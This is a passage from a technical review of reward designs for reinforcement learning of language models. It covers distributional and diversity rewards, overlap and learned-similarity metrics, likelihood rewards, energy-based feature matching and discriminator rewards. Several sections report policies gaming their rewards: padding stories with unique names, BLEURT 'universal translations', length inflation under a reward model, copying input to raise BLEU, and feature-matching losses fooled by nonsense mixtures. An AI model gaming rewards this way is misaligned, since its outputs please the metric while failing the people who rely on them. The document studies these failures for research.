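| Reverse KL | log(*P*\*/*P*) | −0.92 | 0 | +0.69 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ log(*M*/*P*) | −0.18 | 0 | +0.20 |

When the target distribution is uniform and every answer is valid, the L2 reward equals GAPO's reward minus 1. GRPO removes that constant when it subtracts the group's mean reward.

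All four distances rank the categories in the same order, but they divide the correction differently. GRPO's normalisation gives B a positive advantage even though B is exactly on target, because most of the group has a negative reward. With squared L2, each of the two B rollouts gets an advantage of +1.07 and the single C rollout gets +1.68, so the update raises B more than C in total. With forward KL, the advantages are +0.47 and +2.33, so most of the increase goes to C, which is below its target.

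The difference grows as a category becomes rarer. If C's true share fell to 1%, its L2 reward would be 0.24, while its forward KL reward would be 24. In practice, the group size limits this effect. If C appears at all in a group of 16, its measured share is at least 1/16, so its forward KL reward is at most 3.

The distances also give different rewards to a category that the target excludes. The L2 reward is minus the category's share, or only −0.05 at a share of 5%, so the pressure to remove the category fades as it becomes rare. Regardless of share, forward KL gives −1 and Jensen–Shannon gives −0.35. Reverse KL would give minus infinity, so Kulkarni and colleagues replace the zero in the target with a small positive number.

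None of the four rewards can reinforce D, because no rollout belongs to it. If all eight rollouts are in A, all the advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change. A policy that has collapsed onto one category therefore gets no signal from the distributional reward, even though it is far from the target. A very rare category is nearly as hard to recover. If its probability is 2%, about 72% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no example of it.

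### Tests on questions with five right answers

Kulkarni and colleagues first tested the rewards on questions where every listed option is correct, such as naming one of the five oceans. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on such questions for 6,000 steps, with 32 rollouts per group. One target split the answers evenly among the options. The other, a peaked target, excluded the first two options alphabetically and gave each of the other three a third of the answers. In some runs the prompt listed the five options, and in others the model had to supply them.

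The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target on new topics, averaged over three random seeds. The largest possible value is 0.69. The percentage in brackets is the share of answers outside the five valid options, and the divergence excludes these answers.

| Reward | Listed, even target | Listed, peaked target | Unlisted, even target | Unlisted, peaked target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
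| Squared L2 | 0.090 (0.7%) | 0.200 (0.8%) | 0.205 (11.3%) | 0.429 (10.7%) |
| Forward KL | 0.047 (1.9%) | 0.147 (3.1%) | 0.141 (18.1%) | 0.311 (24.4%) |
| Reverse KL | 0.050 (1.4%) | 0.185 (4.0%) | 0.142 (18.8%) | 0.414 (18.6%) |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.072 (0.6%) | 0.191 (1.0%) | 0.202 (11.3%) | 0.414 (9.8%) |

Forward KL matched the target best in every column but produced many invalid answers, almost a quarter of the total in the hardest setting. One possible reason is that its rewards are large. With five options and 32 rollouts, an option that appears once receives a reward of 5.4 under forward KL and 0.17 under squared L2, so a fixed penalty for invalid answers is much smaller relative to the forward KL reward. Jensen–Shannon was the best compromise between fit and validity.

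The peaked target was much harder to match on new topics than on the training topics. With the options listed, forward KL reached 0.020 in training and 0.147 on new topics. A model can learn to avoid two particular oceans without learning the alphabetical rule behind the target. It then has no basis for choosing which two planets or colours to leave out.

### Tests on mathematics and programming

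In the remaining experiments, the category affected how likely an answer was to be correct. On the GSM8K and MATH problem sets, the model could write its solutions in English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi or French. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, it could use Python, C++, Java, Go or JavaScript. The prompts did not specify which language to use. The peaked target excluded English and Chinese for mathematics, and Python and C++ for programming.

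The original model wrote nearly everything in English or Python, so a distributional reward would have had almost no outputs in other languages to reinforce. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore began with supervised training on correct solutions in all five languages. The most accurate checkpoint answered everything in its strongest language, so they chose the starting checkpoint for its coverage of the languages instead. They then ran reinforcement learning for 1,200 steps with 16 rollouts per group, combining the distributional reward with correctness in several ways. As a control, they trained the same starting model on correctness alone.

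The control runs started with a roughly even mixture of languages but came to concentrate on Chinese for GSM8K, Spanish for MATH and mostly Python for CodeContests. The model had originally preferred English for both kinds of mathematics, so that preference does not explain the shift to Chinese and Spanish. The result resembles the process Sinha and colleagues analysed, in which a small lead for one of several equally rewarded outcomes grows during training. However, the languages also differed in accuracy, and the experiment did not separate the two causes.

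Every MaD-RL configuration with an even target matched that target better than the best control run did. The median divergence was below 0.005 on GSM8K and below 0.008 on MATH for all four rewards. The rewards differed more clearly with the peaked target.

| Dataset | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, MaD-RL | Divergence from peaked target, L2 | Divergence from peaked target, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
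| GSM8K | 86.7% | 80.2–84.0% | 0.0218 | 0.0064 |
| MATH | 46.7% | 38.1–45.4% | 0.0291 | 0.0065 |
| CodeContests | 37.9% | 31.7–35.2% | 0.0949 | 0.0059 |

The accuracy ranges cover the medians for the four rewards and both targets. A policy that wrote a quarter of its programs in the two excluded languages and divided the rest evenly would have a divergence of about 0.096, close to the L2 result on CodeContests. The reverse KL result corresponds to less than 2% of programs in those languages. L2's fading penalty for excluded categories may explain some of this gap.

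Reverse KL had the best median fit in five of the six combinations of dataset and target, although forward KL had done best on the simple questions. The researchers do not know what caused the reversal. Changing the weight on correctness affected the fit about as much as changing the distance did, so the ranking of the three stronger rewards is uncertain. The finding that squared L2 is weaker is better supported, since it held in both kinds of experiment.

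Distributional control reduced accuracy by 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points compared with training on correctness alone. A target that moves answers into languages the model handles less well would be expected to cause some loss. At the start of reinforcement learning, 46.5% of the model's C++ programs were correct, compared with 15.1% of its Go programs. Depending on the reward and target, training then raised accuracy in Go to between 16.5% and 21.0% and lowered it in C++ to between 35.2% and 43.8%.

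Those figures may not measure skill in each language. The policy selects the language for each problem, and if it uses Go mostly for easy problems, its Go accuracy rises without any improvement in its Go programming. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the overall loss in accuracy comes from the change in language mixture and how much from changes in ability.

In some runs, a category with a positive target fell below 2% of outputs despite the supervised training. Once it was missing from most groups, the reward could do little to bring it back.

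### A game between the policy and a target

Mohri and colleagues' work on Distributional Alignment Games, published in April 2026, reached some of the same rewards from a different starting point. It considers goals that depend only on final answers, such as spreading probability over many answers or concentrating it on one. The probability of an answer is the total probability of all the chains of reasoning that lead to it. There are far too many chains to list, so optimising a function of these totals directly is impractical.

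Their solution adds an auxiliary distribution *q* over answers and treats training as a game between *q* and the policy:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{q} \;\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log q(z(y))\big] - \Psi(q)$$

Here *z*(*y*) is the final answer of output *y*, and the function Ψ encodes the designer's goal. The policy tries to make the expression small by producing answers to which *q* gives high probability while staying close to the reference model. The distribution *q* changes to make the expression large, subject to Ψ. Mohri and colleagues prove that solving this game also solves the original problem. For a fixed *q*, the best policy is

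$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, q(z(y))$$

Suppose the reference model reaches the answer 7 by two lines of reasoning, with probabilities of 40% and 20%, and reaches 8 by a third line, with probability 40%. If *q* assigns 20% to 7 and 80% to 8, the best policy gives the three lines probabilities of about 18%, 9% and 73%. The two lines that reach 7 keep their two-to-one ratio because *q* depends only on the answer.

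In practice, the algorithm alternates between two steps. It samples a group and computes *q* from the answers, then rewards each rollout with log *q* of its answer and runs a GRPO update. The choice of goal determines *q*. A goal of agreement leads to the majority-vote reward of Coherence-GRPO. If the goal is to maximise the entropy of the answers, the reward becomes

$$r(z) = -\log \frac{\text{count}(z)}{K}$$

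where *K* is the group size. Other researchers had already used this inverse-frequency reward as a heuristic, and the game gives it a justification. Replacing entropy with the probability that two sampled answers differ leads to a reward of 1 − count(*z*)/*K*, which has an upper limit of 1. If the designer supplies a target distribution *Q*, the reward is log *Q*(*z*) minus the logarithm of the observed frequency.

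These rewards equal the MaD-RL rewards, in some cases after subtracting a constant. In the group of eight, the inverse-frequency reward is 0.47 for A, 1.39 for B and 2.08 for C. Subtracting log 4, about 1.39, from each gives the reverse KL rewards in the earlier table. The reward 1 − count/*K* differs from the squared L2 reward only by a constant, and the reward with a chosen *Q* is exactly the reverse KL reward. The game formulation adds a proof about the overall optimum, which the derivative alone does not provide, and covers goals without fixed target shares, such as agreement.

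### Errors from small groups

All these formulas use the policy's true probability of an answer, but the program has only an estimate from the group. Mohri, Schneider and Zhong (2026), in *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, examined what happens when a reward applies a logarithm to that estimate. Because a logarithm curves downwards, overestimates of a frequency raise it by less than equal underestimates lower it. The average logarithm is therefore too low, by approximately

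$$\frac{1 - q}{2Kq}$$

where *q* is the true probability of the answer. With 16 rollouts, the error is about 0.03 for an answer with a probability of 50% and about 0.59 for one with a probability of 5%. Mohri and colleagues call this an anti-exploration penalty, since a reward of log *q* would underrate rare answers most.

Their formula treats the estimate as if it came from a separate sample, but in GRPO a rollout counts towards the frequency of its own answer. Under the inverse-frequency reward, which is minus the logarithm of the observed frequency, rare answers therefore receive too little, rather than too much as the formula would imply. The observed frequency of a rewarded answer is never below 1/16, so its reward never exceeds log 16, or 2.77. The correct reward for an answer with a probability of 5% is 3.00, but rollouts that give this answer receive only 2.32 on average.

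One remedy is to use a reward without a logarithm. The observed frequency is correct on average, so a reward that is linear in it, such as 1 − count/*K*, has no such error. Counting a rollout towards its own frequency only shrinks the average update slightly. Rewards that use higher powers of the frequency need a small adjustment. To estimate *q*², for example, the program computes

$$\frac{X(X-1)}{K(K-1)}$$

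where *X* is the answer's count. If an answer appears four times in 16 rollouts, this gives 0.05, while simply squaring the frequency gives 0.0625.

No adjustment can completely remove the error in estimating a logarithm from counts. The average reward is a polynomial in *q* whatever reward the program assigns to each count, and a logarithm is not a polynomial. Mohri and colleagues prove that the smallest achievable worst-case error, after weighting by *q*, shrinks in proportion to 1/*K*². Correcting the logarithm with the error formula above does not achieve this rate, because the formula is inaccurate for answers with probabilities near 1/*K*. Their method instead calculates a table of the best reward for each count from 0 to *K* before training. Looking up a reward during training takes no more computation than a logarithm. A variant has slightly more bias but less noise.

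The paper proves these results but does not test them by training a language model. In most of the experiments by Kulkarni and colleagues, which used groups of 16 and 32 and did not correct for bias, squared L2 had the worst fit of MaD-RL's four rewards. It is the only one of the four that is linear in the frequency, so it should be the best if only bias matters. In their setting, a stronger correction for rare categories seems to have mattered more than an unbiased one.

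### Counting genres and tones in short stories

Programs can easily identify a text's language, but many other categories require judgement. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) rewarded variety in nine genres, three styles and three tones, using a second language model to label each story. That model agreed with people on 82% to 92% of the labels, about as often as people agreed with each other.

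They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 18 million tokens of fiction, then used GRPO with ten stories per prompt. Ten stories cannot divide evenly into three tones, so the ideal counts are 4, 3 and 3. For each of the three labels, a story's score depends on how far its category's count *n* is from the nearest ideal count:

$$S = 1 - \frac{\min(|n - c_L|,\, |n - c_H|)}{G - c_H}$$

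Here *c*_L and *c*_H are the lower and higher ideal counts, 3 and 4 for tones, and *G* is the group size. A further deduction applies when too many categories have the same ideal count. If eight stories are sombre, one is neutral and one is humorous, the sombre stories score 0.33 each and the other two score 0.67 each, so the reward favours the rarer tones.

The formula does not account for whether a category is too common or too rare, which can reverse this preference. If the counts are 5, 4 and 1, the stories in the three tones score 0.83, 1 and 0.67. The story in the rarest tone scores lowest, although that tone is underrepresented. A MaD-RL reward would score that story highest, because the reward depends on the direction of the gap as well as its size.

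A policy can earn rewards for variety by writing text that is varied but worthless. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos therefore give a diversity reward only to stories that pass at least two of three yes-or-no quality checks: whether the story follows the prompt, is complete, and avoids comments about itself. They also give a reward of −1 to any story with fewer than 50 words, too little variety in vocabulary, stray formatting code, or text that the judge finds incoherent or ungrammatical.

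One part of the reward led to specification gaming. It favoured stories whose named people and places did not appear in the rest of the group, and it averaged over all the names in a story. A story with one name shared by every other story and one unique name averages 0.5, before a further adjustment. Adding eight more unique names raises the average to 0.9 without removing the shared one. In an early version, the number of unique names per group rose from 28 to 62, and a penalty for unusual numbers of names reduced it only to 49. The final version stops extra names from diluting the average once a story has as many names as the original model normally used. This reduced the number of unique names to 26 and the number of repeated names from 4.7 to 1.5.

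After the full training, the average group contained about 3.4 of the nine genres, up from 1.9, and coverage of the three tones rose from 60% to 83%. The share of complete stories rose from 73% to 99%. People who compared sets of five stories rated variety at 3.87 out of 5 for this method, against 2.95 and 2.82 for two other training methods. The average difference in meaning between stories also rose to about three quarters of that between human stories written for the same prompts.

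The preliminary training on fiction was important for these gains. When the researchers applied the same reward directly to the original model, genre coverage rose only from 21% to 25%, and tone coverage did not change. They attribute the difference to the fiction giving the policy a wider range of stories to sample from. This fits the difficulty with category D, since a reward based on counts can only increase what the policy already produces.

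Some methods don't use categories. *SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) converts each rollout into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how similar the rollouts in a group are. It then calculates how much the group's diversity would change without each rollout and adds this amount, multiplied by a weight, to that rollout's advantage. For a 7-billion-parameter model, adding this term to GRPO raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 47.2% to 52.8%. The method needs no classifier, but the designer cannot specify particular proportions. In the short-story experiments, replacing the category rewards with a reward for distance in meaning produced a similar spread of meanings but left style coverage at 54%, compared with 80% for the category rewards.

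## Rewards that compare text features with those of reference text

A designer who has no list of categories may still have examples of good text, such as professional translations or working programs. The reward program can then compare each output with a reference text. The simplest comparisons score each output independently of the policy's other outputs. A more elaborate method compares averages over many outputs.

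### Shared words

Translation researchers have used BLEU since 2002 to compare a machine's translation with a human one. It counts the sequences of one to four words that the two texts share:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\, e^{1 - r/c}\right) \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here *p*ₙ is the share of the output's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference, *c* is the output's length and *r* is the reference's. The first factor penalises short outputs, so an output half as long as the reference keeps 37% of its score.

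BLEU rewards matching the reference's wording and length, whether or not the meaning is the same. Suppose the reference is "The meeting starts at nine tomorrow morning". Changing "nine" to "ten" makes the sentence wrong, but it still scores 0.49. "We meet at 9 a.m. tomorrow" is correct but scores zero because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference.

Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?*, trained small models with BLEU, ROUGE (a related family of overlap measures) and other metrics as rewards. One task was to write a sentence containing certain words, and another was to describe the data in a table. On both tasks, policies without prior supervised training learned to repeat parts of the input. Copying easily increases overlap because the reference shares many words with the input. The KL penalty did not help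 because it kept the policy close to a model that could not do the task. Supervised training beforehand reduced the copying.

Overlap works better with modern models than this history suggests. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, compared BLEU with people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. When BLEU used five references written by other language models, people preferred the higher-scoring answer in 74.2% of cases. A reward model with 8 billion parameters matched people's choices in 76.7% of cases, and always choosing the longer answer matched them in 65.1%. BLEU's agreement with people depended on the quality of the references, and with a single reference from a model of half a billion parameters it fell to 60.9%, lower than always choosing the longer answer.

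GRPO with BLEU as the reward raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's average score on four tests of instruction following from 34.3 to 44.6. Using the reward model instead gave 45.9, and supervised training on the same references gave 40.0. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, supervised training did slightly better than either reward.

The word sequences that a long answer shares with the reference can help indicate its quality. For example, when a user asked for the world population in 2000, the better answer had the same figure, 6.1 billion, and the same headings as the reference. BLEU agreed poorly with the other judgements in mathematics, where correct expressions can look very different.

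### Learned similarity

A trained scoring model can recognise a paraphrase that BLEU would miss, but it can also give high scores to bad text, which a policy can then learn to produce. BLEURT is a neural network that scores a translation against a reference. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) describes translation models trained to maximise such scores. Some learned to produce a "universal translation", a single text that scores highly against any reference. One scored 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you".

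PrefBERT is a more recent model of this kind with 150 million parameters. Given a reference and an output, it predicts the score a rater would give the output from 1 to 5, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained it on 19,000 rated answers and used it as a GRPO reward for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They compared it with three other rewards: ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order; BERTScore, which compares a network's representations of the words; and a general reward model that sees no reference.

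| Reward | Rating by GPT-4 (1–5) | Rating by people (1–5) | Words per answer | Answers with markdown formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 | 28.9% |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 | 21.9% |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 | 24.0% |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 | 81.3% |
| General reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 | 66.8% |

The general reward model favoured longer answers, and by step 60 the policy trained with it was filling the maximum of 1,024 tokens. GPT-4 rated this policy's answers highest of the group, while people rated them lowest. PrefBERT also seems to favour markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, although the raters often found this helpful. In the ROUGE-L policy's answers, 8.6% of word pairs were repeats, compared with 4.7% for the original model.

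Small differences between the human ratings mean little. Four of the researchers rated the answers without knowing which model had written each one. PrefBERT's overall rating of 3.36 is also lower than its published rating on each of the three datasets, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

### The likelihood of the text

A designer can train a specialist model on reference texts, then reward the policy for text to which the specialist assigns high probability. This uses the references without comparing each output with one of them. The reward for each token *y*ᵢ is log π_s(*y*ᵢ), where π_s(*y*ᵢ) is the specialist's probability for that token given the text so far.

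This reward favours predictable text. Suppose the specialist begins a story in one of three ways, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A policy that uses the openings in these proportions earns −1.03 on average, which is less than the −0.69 earned by always using the most common one. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) call this triviality bias in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*. They prove that, at each step, a policy maximises this reward by choosing the specialist's most likely next token. As training continued, their policies produced less varied text and relied more on stock phrases.

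Their correction compares the specialist with the same model before it learned from the references, π_b. The corrected reward for a token is

$$r = \log \pi_s + k\,(1 - \pi_s)^{\lambda} \log \frac{\pi_s}{\pi_b}$$

with *k* = 3 and λ = 2. The logarithm of the ratio is positive for tokens that the references made more likely. The factor (1 − π_s)^λ reduces the correction for tokens that are already almost certain. Suppose both models give a common word a probability of 90%. Its reward is log 0.9, or −0.11, with or without the correction. A distinctive word that rose from 5% to 30% earns −1.20 without the correction and +1.43 with it.

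Wang and colleagues average these rewards over the output, so the rewards don't favour short texts the way the likelihood reward tested by Mittal and colleagues did. During GRPO, they also add a reference text to each group, which usually raises the baseline that the policy's outputs have to beat. The correction raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's nine writing scores by 0.1 to 3.2 points compared with the plain likelihood reward, with the largest gain in literature and arts. Language models judged all the writing.

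The correction also raised average accuracy in mathematics, from 48.9% to 50.2% for one model and from 31.9% to 33.6% for another. Removing the log π_s term and keeping only the correction hurt performance, lowering the score on one writing test from 86.4 to 72.0, below that of the original model.

Wang and colleagues argue that the correction stops the policy from collapsing onto a fixed pattern, but their argument concerns how predictable the words are within a single text, not how much texts differ from each other. Because the two comparison models are frozen, each text still has a fixed score. The best policy for a prompt is therefore still to repeat the highest-scoring text, though that text may be more interesting than before. In the experiments, entropy still fell with the correction, but more slowly.

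The same reasoning applies to BLEU and PrefBERT, since a graded score, unlike an exact-match reward, usually favours one text over every other.

### Energy-based fine-tuning

Jelassi and colleagues reward a whole mixture of outputs by comparing average features. Their method, energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), runs a context followed by a continuation *y* through a frozen copy of the starting model. It records the copy's activations at the last token, 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the layers. It then scales each of these three vectors to length 1 and joins them into one feature vector φ(*y*) with thousands of entries.

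For a given context, the feature-matching loss is the squared distance between the policy's average features and the reference average:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FM}} = \big\|\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim \pi}[\phi(\hat{y})] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[\phi(y)] \,\big\|^2$$

Here *p* is the distribution of reference continuations. The data usually contain only one continuation for each context, so the program cannot calculate the second average and uses the features of that continuation instead. This raises the expected loss by the variance of the reference features, but that variance does not depend on the policy, so the expected gradient stays the same.

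Differentiating the loss gives a reward for each of the *n* rollouts:

$$r_j = \underbrace{2\,\phi(\hat{y}_j) \cdot \phi(y)}_{\text{alignment}} \; - \; \underbrace{\frac{2}{n-1} \sum_{k \neq j} \phi(\hat{y}_j) \cdot \phi(\hat{y}_k)}_{\text{diversity}}$$

The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, so it is large when they point in the same direction. The alignment term rewards a rollout for resembling the reference, and the diversity term penalises it for resembling the other rollouts. If each category had its own feature, equal to 1 for outputs in that category and 0 otherwise, this reward would be twice MaD-RL's squared L2 reward.

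Suppose a context has two equally common reference continuations, with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), which average to (0.5, 0.5). Another continuation, *u*, has features (0.707, 0.707), halfway between the two references in direction. The alignment term, averaged over the references, is 1 for each reference continuation and 1.41 for *u*. Without the diversity term, the reward is just a similarity score, and the best policy always produces *u*, which matches neither reference.

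The diversity term changes the ranking. Once the policy always produces *u*, its average features are too large in both entries. The expected reward is then −0.59 for *u* and would be −0.41 for each reference continuation.

Jelassi and colleagues tested this by multiplying the diversity term by 0, 0.5 or 1. They measured cross-entropy, which is low when a model gives high probability to held-out reference text. With feature matching alone, weakening or removing the diversity term made cross-entropy rise during training. Cross-entropy kept falling at all three settings when they added the ordinary supervised training loss, which is cross-entropy itself, with a weight of 0.1.

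### Results on code and translation

The main experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for Python programming and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for translation. During training, the policy wrote four continuations from each of many points in a reference text. Each continuation was eight tokens long for code and four for translation. For comparison, Jelassi and colleagues trained some copies of the models by supervised learning and others by reinforcement learning, with unit tests as the reward for code and BLEU for translation.

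Coding accuracy in the table is an average over three benchmarks. COMET is a learned measure of translation quality. Lower values are better for the cross-entropy and feature-matching losses.

| Training | Code, one attempt | Code, pass@16 | Code, cross-entropy | Code, feature loss | Translation, COMET | Translation, cross-entropy | Translation, feature loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 | 0.361 | 0.644 | 1.870 | 0.637 |
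| Supervised | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 | 0.315 | 0.717 | 1.782 | 0.690 |
| Unit tests or BLEU | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 | 0.442 | 0.697 | 2.454 | 0.641 |
| EBFT | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 | 0.258 | 0.725 | 1.670 | 0.578 |

EBFT performed as well as training on unit tests, without running any code. It also made the reference programs more likely, while training on unit tests made them much less likely. This drop is consistent with the narrowing that pass/fail rewards cause. EBFT's feature loss was lower even for continuations much longer than the eight tokens used in training.

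Surprisingly, EBFT also reached a lower cross-entropy than supervised training. Most EBFT runs included some supervised loss, but this doesn't fully explain the result, because cross-entropy on code still fell to about 0.25 with feature matching alone.

The comparison somewhat favours EBFT, because the table gives each method's best results and Jelassi and colleagues tried nine combinations of settings for EBFT but only two for the unit-test and BLEU rewards. The gap also shrank when training began from a model already given one round of supervised learning. From that start, unit tests gave a pass@1 of 52.9%, compared with 50.8% for EBFT, and BLEU training reached a COMET score of 0.724, compared with 0.734 for EBFT. EBFT is also slow. One pass through the coding data took about 36 hours on two processors, compared with 28 hours for unit tests and half an hour on one processor for supervised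 training.

The translation runs again show the limits of word overlap. When training started from the supervised model, the policy trained on BLEU had the highest BLEU score for a single attempt, at 0.195 compared with 0.185 for EBFT. With the best of 16 attempts, it reached only 0.269, compared with 0.286 for EBFT, which suggests that its attempts varied less. One policy trained on BLEU translated "there are no more available rooms" into French as "there are more rooms". It had left out only the short negation word, which reduces overlap very little.

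EBFT's clearest practical advantage is that it works without a checker. On raw GitHub code, which has no unit tests, it raised pass@1 from 41.9% to 52.4%, while supervised training reached 46.7%.

### Can a policy match the features without matching the text?

Jelassi and colleagues write that the loss "cannot be fooled" if the feature map is expressive enough. This is true by definition, because they call a feature map expressive enough when matching the average features implies matching the whole distribution. The loss is then a proper scoring rule. They suggest that their own features come close to meeting this condition, but do not prove it.

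The features do meet the condition when a context has only one possible continuation. All the feature vectors have the same length, and the average of different vectors of equal length is always shorter. A policy's average features can therefore match those of a single reference only if every output has the same features as the reference.

When there are several references, a policy can match their average features without producing any of them. The earlier references, with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), average (0.5, 0.5). If some continuation has features −*u* = (−0.707, −0.707), a policy that produces text with features *u* 85% of the time and −*u* 15% of the time averages (0.495, 0.495), which is almost the same.

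| Policy | Average features | Loss | Loss with a third feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reference 50% | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| References 60% and 40% | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Always the first reference | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always *u* | (0.707, 0.707) | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| *u* 85%, −*u* 15% | (0.495, 0.495) | 0.00005 | 0.25 |

The last policy never produces a reference continuation, yet its loss is about 400 times smaller than that of a policy that produces only references, but in slightly wrong proportions. Training on this reward can even move a policy towards it. When the policy always produces *u*, the expected reward for −*u* is +0.59, higher than for either reference. If −*u* is nonsense that happens to have the opposite features, occasional nonsense gets a higher expected reward than a correct answer.

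Richer features can remove this solution. Suppose we add a third feature, the product of the first two. It is 0 for both references and 0.5 for both *u* and −*u*, so the last policy's loss rises to 0.25. If the first two features always form a vector of length 1, only an even mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1) now has zero loss.

A few thousand features cannot distinguish every distribution over real text, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁴⁰ continuations of eight tokens. Whenever the references cover more continuations than the number of features plus one, some other distribution has exactly the same average feature values. That distribution may differ only in how often it produces each reference, which could be harmless, but the loss does not guarantee that.

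The experiments give little evidence that richer features caused EBFT's gains. Replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter feature network with a 7-billion-parameter one made little difference, and a network with random weights did only slightly worse. Unlike a discriminator, which learns new features during training, these networks stay frozen, so any weakness in them persists.

Whitening made more difference. Features that vary together or take large values can dominate the loss, so whitening rescales the feature space based on the policy's own rollouts to prevent any direction from dominating. But whitening is linear, so any policy whose average features matched the reference average before whitening still matches it afterwards.

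With few rollouts, whitening can also hide differences between references. If the rollouts contain only *u* and −*u*, they vary along a single line, and whitening discards everything off that line. Both references then have the same whitened features, (0.5, 0.5), although they differ in the original space.

Whitening also changes what the diversity term measures. Jelassi and colleagues prove that when the feature space is much larger than the group, the whitened vectors of any two rollouts with different features have a dot product of zero. The diversity term is therefore zero for four different rollouts, even if they are close paraphrases. It is 1.33 for a rollout that appears twice and 2 for one that appears four times. In the main experiments, the term penalised exact repetition but not similarity. Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge that the whitened reward no longer minimises one particular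 loss.

Cross-entropy provides a separate check, because it is infinite for a policy that never produces the references. It fell in the EBFT runs, even with feature matching alone, so those policies had not adopted a solution like the mixture of *u* and −*u*. Adding the supervised loss to the objective rules out such a solution, because only the reference distribution then minimises the total, whatever the features. Rare bad outputs still raise cross-entropy only slightly. A policy that produces the references in the right proportions 90% of the time and nonsense the other 10% has a cross-entropy only 0.11 above the minimum.

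## Rewards from a discriminator trained on human examples

Adversarial imitation replaces EBFT's frozen features with a discriminator that is continually trained to distinguish the policy's outputs from demonstrations (examples of the desired behaviour, ideally produced by people). The policy receives a higher reward when the discriminator assigns a higher probability to its output being a demonstration.

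Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this method of training two models against each other in 2014 as generative adversarial networks. In 2016, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon adapted it to reinforcement learning as generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a policy learns to imitate an expert from recorded examples.

### The best possible discriminator

For a given prompt, let ρ(*z*) be the probability that a demonstration has content *z*, and π(*z*) the probability that one of the policy's outputs does. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of both, its training maximises

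$$\sum_z \big[\rho(z) \log D(z) + \pi(z) \log(1 - D(z))\big]$$

where *D*(*z*) is its estimate that the text is a demonstration. For each *z*, the derivative is zero when ρ/*D* equals π/(1 − *D*), so the best discriminator is

$$D^*(z) = \frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z) + \pi(z)}$$

Suppose 10% of human stories are ominous, but 50% of the policy's are. The best discriminator gives an ominous story a *D* of 0.1/0.6, or 0.17, and any other story 0.9/1.4, or 0.64. If *D* is the reward, training makes ominous stories rarer. Once the two shares match, both kinds of story get the same reward, 0.5. A category reward could make the same correction, but only if the designer thought to count ominous stories.

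The policy's average reward against this discriminator is

$$\sum_z \pi(z) D^*(z) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4} \sum_z \frac{(\rho(z) - \pi(z))^2}{\rho(z) + \pi(z)}$$

The last sum is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which is 0 when the distributions match and 2 when they do not overlap. In the example it is 0.38, and the average reward is 0.40. Damani and colleagues therefore describe this reward as minimising the Le Cam divergence.

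That is true of the average reward once the discriminator has caught up with the policy. A single policy update, however, treats the discriminator as fixed. By the derivative rule behind MaD-RL, such an update reduces a related measure, the KL divergence from the demonstrations to the midpoint of the two distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\rho \,\Big\|\, \frac{\rho + \pi}{2}\right)$$

Both measures are zero only when the distributions match exactly. A real discriminator is a network trained on limited data, so it only approximates either measure.

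### Adding a checker

The method that Damani and colleagues propose, Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL), multiplies the discriminator's score by a pass/fail reward:

$$R(x, y, y^*) = \mathbf{1}\{y \equiv y^*\} \cdot D(\phi(y), x)$$

Here φ(*y*) is the part or summary of the output that the discriminator sees. Because the correctness score and the discriminator's score are multiplied, a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 however human it looks. If they were added, a wrong answer could still get a positive reward for looking human. The expected reward is the policy's pass rate multiplied by the average value of *D* among its passing outputs.

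The researchers considered three other ways to turn *D* into a reward. The table shows what a passing output would earn under each.

| Reward | *D* = 0.1 | *D* = 0.5 | *D* = 0.999 | Related divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *D* | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.999 | Vincze–Le Cam |
| log(*D*/(1 − *D*)) | −2.20 | 0 | 6.91 | Reverse KL |
| −log(1 − *D*) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 6.91 | Half of Jensen–Shannon |
| √(*D*/(1 − *D*)) | 0.33 | 1.00 | 31.6 | Squared Hellinger |

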